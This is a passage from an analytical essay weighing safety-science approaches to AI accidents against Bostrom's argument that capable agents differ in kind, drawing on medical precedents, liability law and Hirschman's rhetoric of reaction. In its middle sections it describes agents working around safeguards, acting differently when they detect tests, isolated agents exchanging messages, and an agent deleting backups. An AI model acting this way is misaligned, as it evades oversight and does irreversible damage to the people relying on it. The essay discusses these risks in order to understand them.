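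Some of Kroll and colleagues' own examples also fit the claim poorly. The developers of the healthcare algorithm that overlooked Black patients were worried about bias but did not see that past spending was a biased measure of illness. Kroll and colleagues also hold that unforeseen interactions can cause accidents even when every component works as designed. They could answer that people at least knew the general kind of hazard, but that knowledge is often not enough to prevent a particular accident.

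### The case that capable agents differ in kind

Kroll and colleagues name the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky among those who treat AI as a new kind of danger. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains much of the best argument for that position.

Engineers have made most technologies safer by investigating failures, such as airliner crashes, and correcting their causes. This works partly because a metal part does not behave differently when someone inspects it. A capable AI agent may not fit this pattern. It searches for plans to complete its task, and a better search will find some that its designers never considered, including ways around their safeguards. Good behavior by a weak version is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave. If the agent can distinguish a test from real use, its good behavior in tests is also poor evidence of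 how it will behave in use. And if it becomes capable enough, it might do something that nobody can reverse, leaving no chance to learn from the failure.

Bostrom is mainly concerned with agents that have the wrong goal, which is a different problem from honest error, but most of his argument does not depend on the goal. An agent that is only trying to finish its user's task may treat a blocked connection as a fault to work around. In 2026, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents, whatever their motives, found a way to exchange tens of thousands of messages, which has no parallel among airliners.

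Safety science has always had to deal with intelligent components, namely people, and bank staff and nurses get around rules too. But a supervisor can usually understand what a colleague did, and the colleague has a job to lose. Neither may be true of an AI agent that is much better at the task than its supervisors.

Kroll and colleagues' argument fits the accidents so far better than Bostrom's. An update that went to every customer at once, a release process that didn't test for flattery, and a cybersecurity test that someone connected to the internet by mistake are all familiar kinds of failure. Bostrom's argument becomes more important as agents improve, because every step depends on how capable they are.

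Nobody has yet shown, however, that the methods of safety science reduce AI accidents. Kroll and colleagues favor a method called STAMP. Analysts using it map who or what controls each part of a system and what feedback each controller gets, then look for conditions that could lead to an accident. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether STAMP will be as useful for AI as it has been elsewhere.

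### Differences that lower or raise the risk

In some ways, the medical precedents overstate the risk of AI accidents. Logs make an AI agent's errors easier to trace than a doctor's, and a developer can simultaneously correct every copy of the agent that it hosts.

Software engineers can also rehearse accidents by deliberately causing failures, which hospitals can't do with patients. In chaos engineering, engineers break part of a working system to see whether the rest recovers. A company could test its AI agents this way in a copy of its network, for instance by corrupting a backup and checking whether any agent detects it.

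AI models have also been trained on accounts of many of these precedents. If someone proposes to judge a heart drug by its effect on heart rhythm alone, a current model can describe what happened in CAST. But being able to describe a precedent does not guarantee that a model will act on its lesson. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, agents often failed even after seeing a warning sign.

Other differences mean the precedents understate the risk. Because AI systems act quickly and their errors are correlated, one mistake can be repeated thousands of times before anyone notices. A bad heart drug harms only the people who take it, but one general-purpose model may advise patients, pay suppliers and write software, so the same flaw can do damage in all three fields.

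Legal liability for AI may also be weaker than for medicine. Kroll and colleagues describe how blame tends to fall on the person operating an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide but did not charge the company. If a hospital blames a nurse for missing a chatbot's dangerous advice about a drug, the chatbot's developer has less reason to fix the fault.

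The European Union's revised product liability law, which applies to products sold from December 2026, counts software as a product. That should make it easier for injured people to claim against developers. But the law does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes, so it would not have helped the company whose agent deleted the auditors' backups.

The medical record probably overstates the danger from common AI errors that somebody notices at once, because such errors are easy to trace and correct. It probably understates the danger from rare errors that many copies of an AI system share, and from harm that takes years to appear.

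### "It will backfire"

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman examined two centuries of arguments against reform and found three that kept recurring. Opponents claimed that a reform would make the problem worse, change nothing, or endanger an earlier achievement. They predicted that wider voting rights would lead to tyranny and that aid to the poor would create more poverty. Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes backfire. But opponents have predicted this about nearly every reform, including many that worked, so the prediction alone is hardly evidence against any of them.

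A list of treatments that killed patients can be used to argue against either adopting AI or regulating it. Someone can cite flecainide as a reason not to let AI systems read mammograms, or as a reason not to regulate AI, since a regulation is also an intervention and may have unanticipated consequences. Neither argument includes anything specific about mammograms or the regulation. A useful warning would describe the steps that would lead to harm and the evidence that would show the harm was not happening.

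Hirschman also criticized reformers for claiming that disaster was certain unless people adopted their plan. People who want to halt AI development can make this mistake, as can people who want to win a race to build it.

Doing nothing can also cause harm. In NOHARM, recommending no action would have risked severe harm more often than following any of the models. A real example is the delay in recognizing that streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, saves lives after a heart attack. Joseph Lau and colleagues showed in 1992 that the combined results of eight small trials had been enough to establish this by 1973. Nobody had combined the results at the time, and researchers went on to enroll more than 34,000 patients in 25 further trials, many of whom did not get the drug.

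A trial of about 17,000 patients persuaded most doctors in 1988 that streptokinase worked. Within five weeks, 9.2% of the patients given the drug had died of heart or blood-vessel disease, compared with 12.0% of those given a placebo, which is about one life saved for every 36 patients treated. An AI system that could combine the results of the eight earlier trials might have saved many of the patients who went without the drug in those 15 years. Their deaths do not appear in any list of harmful treatments, because they resulted from not giving a drug.
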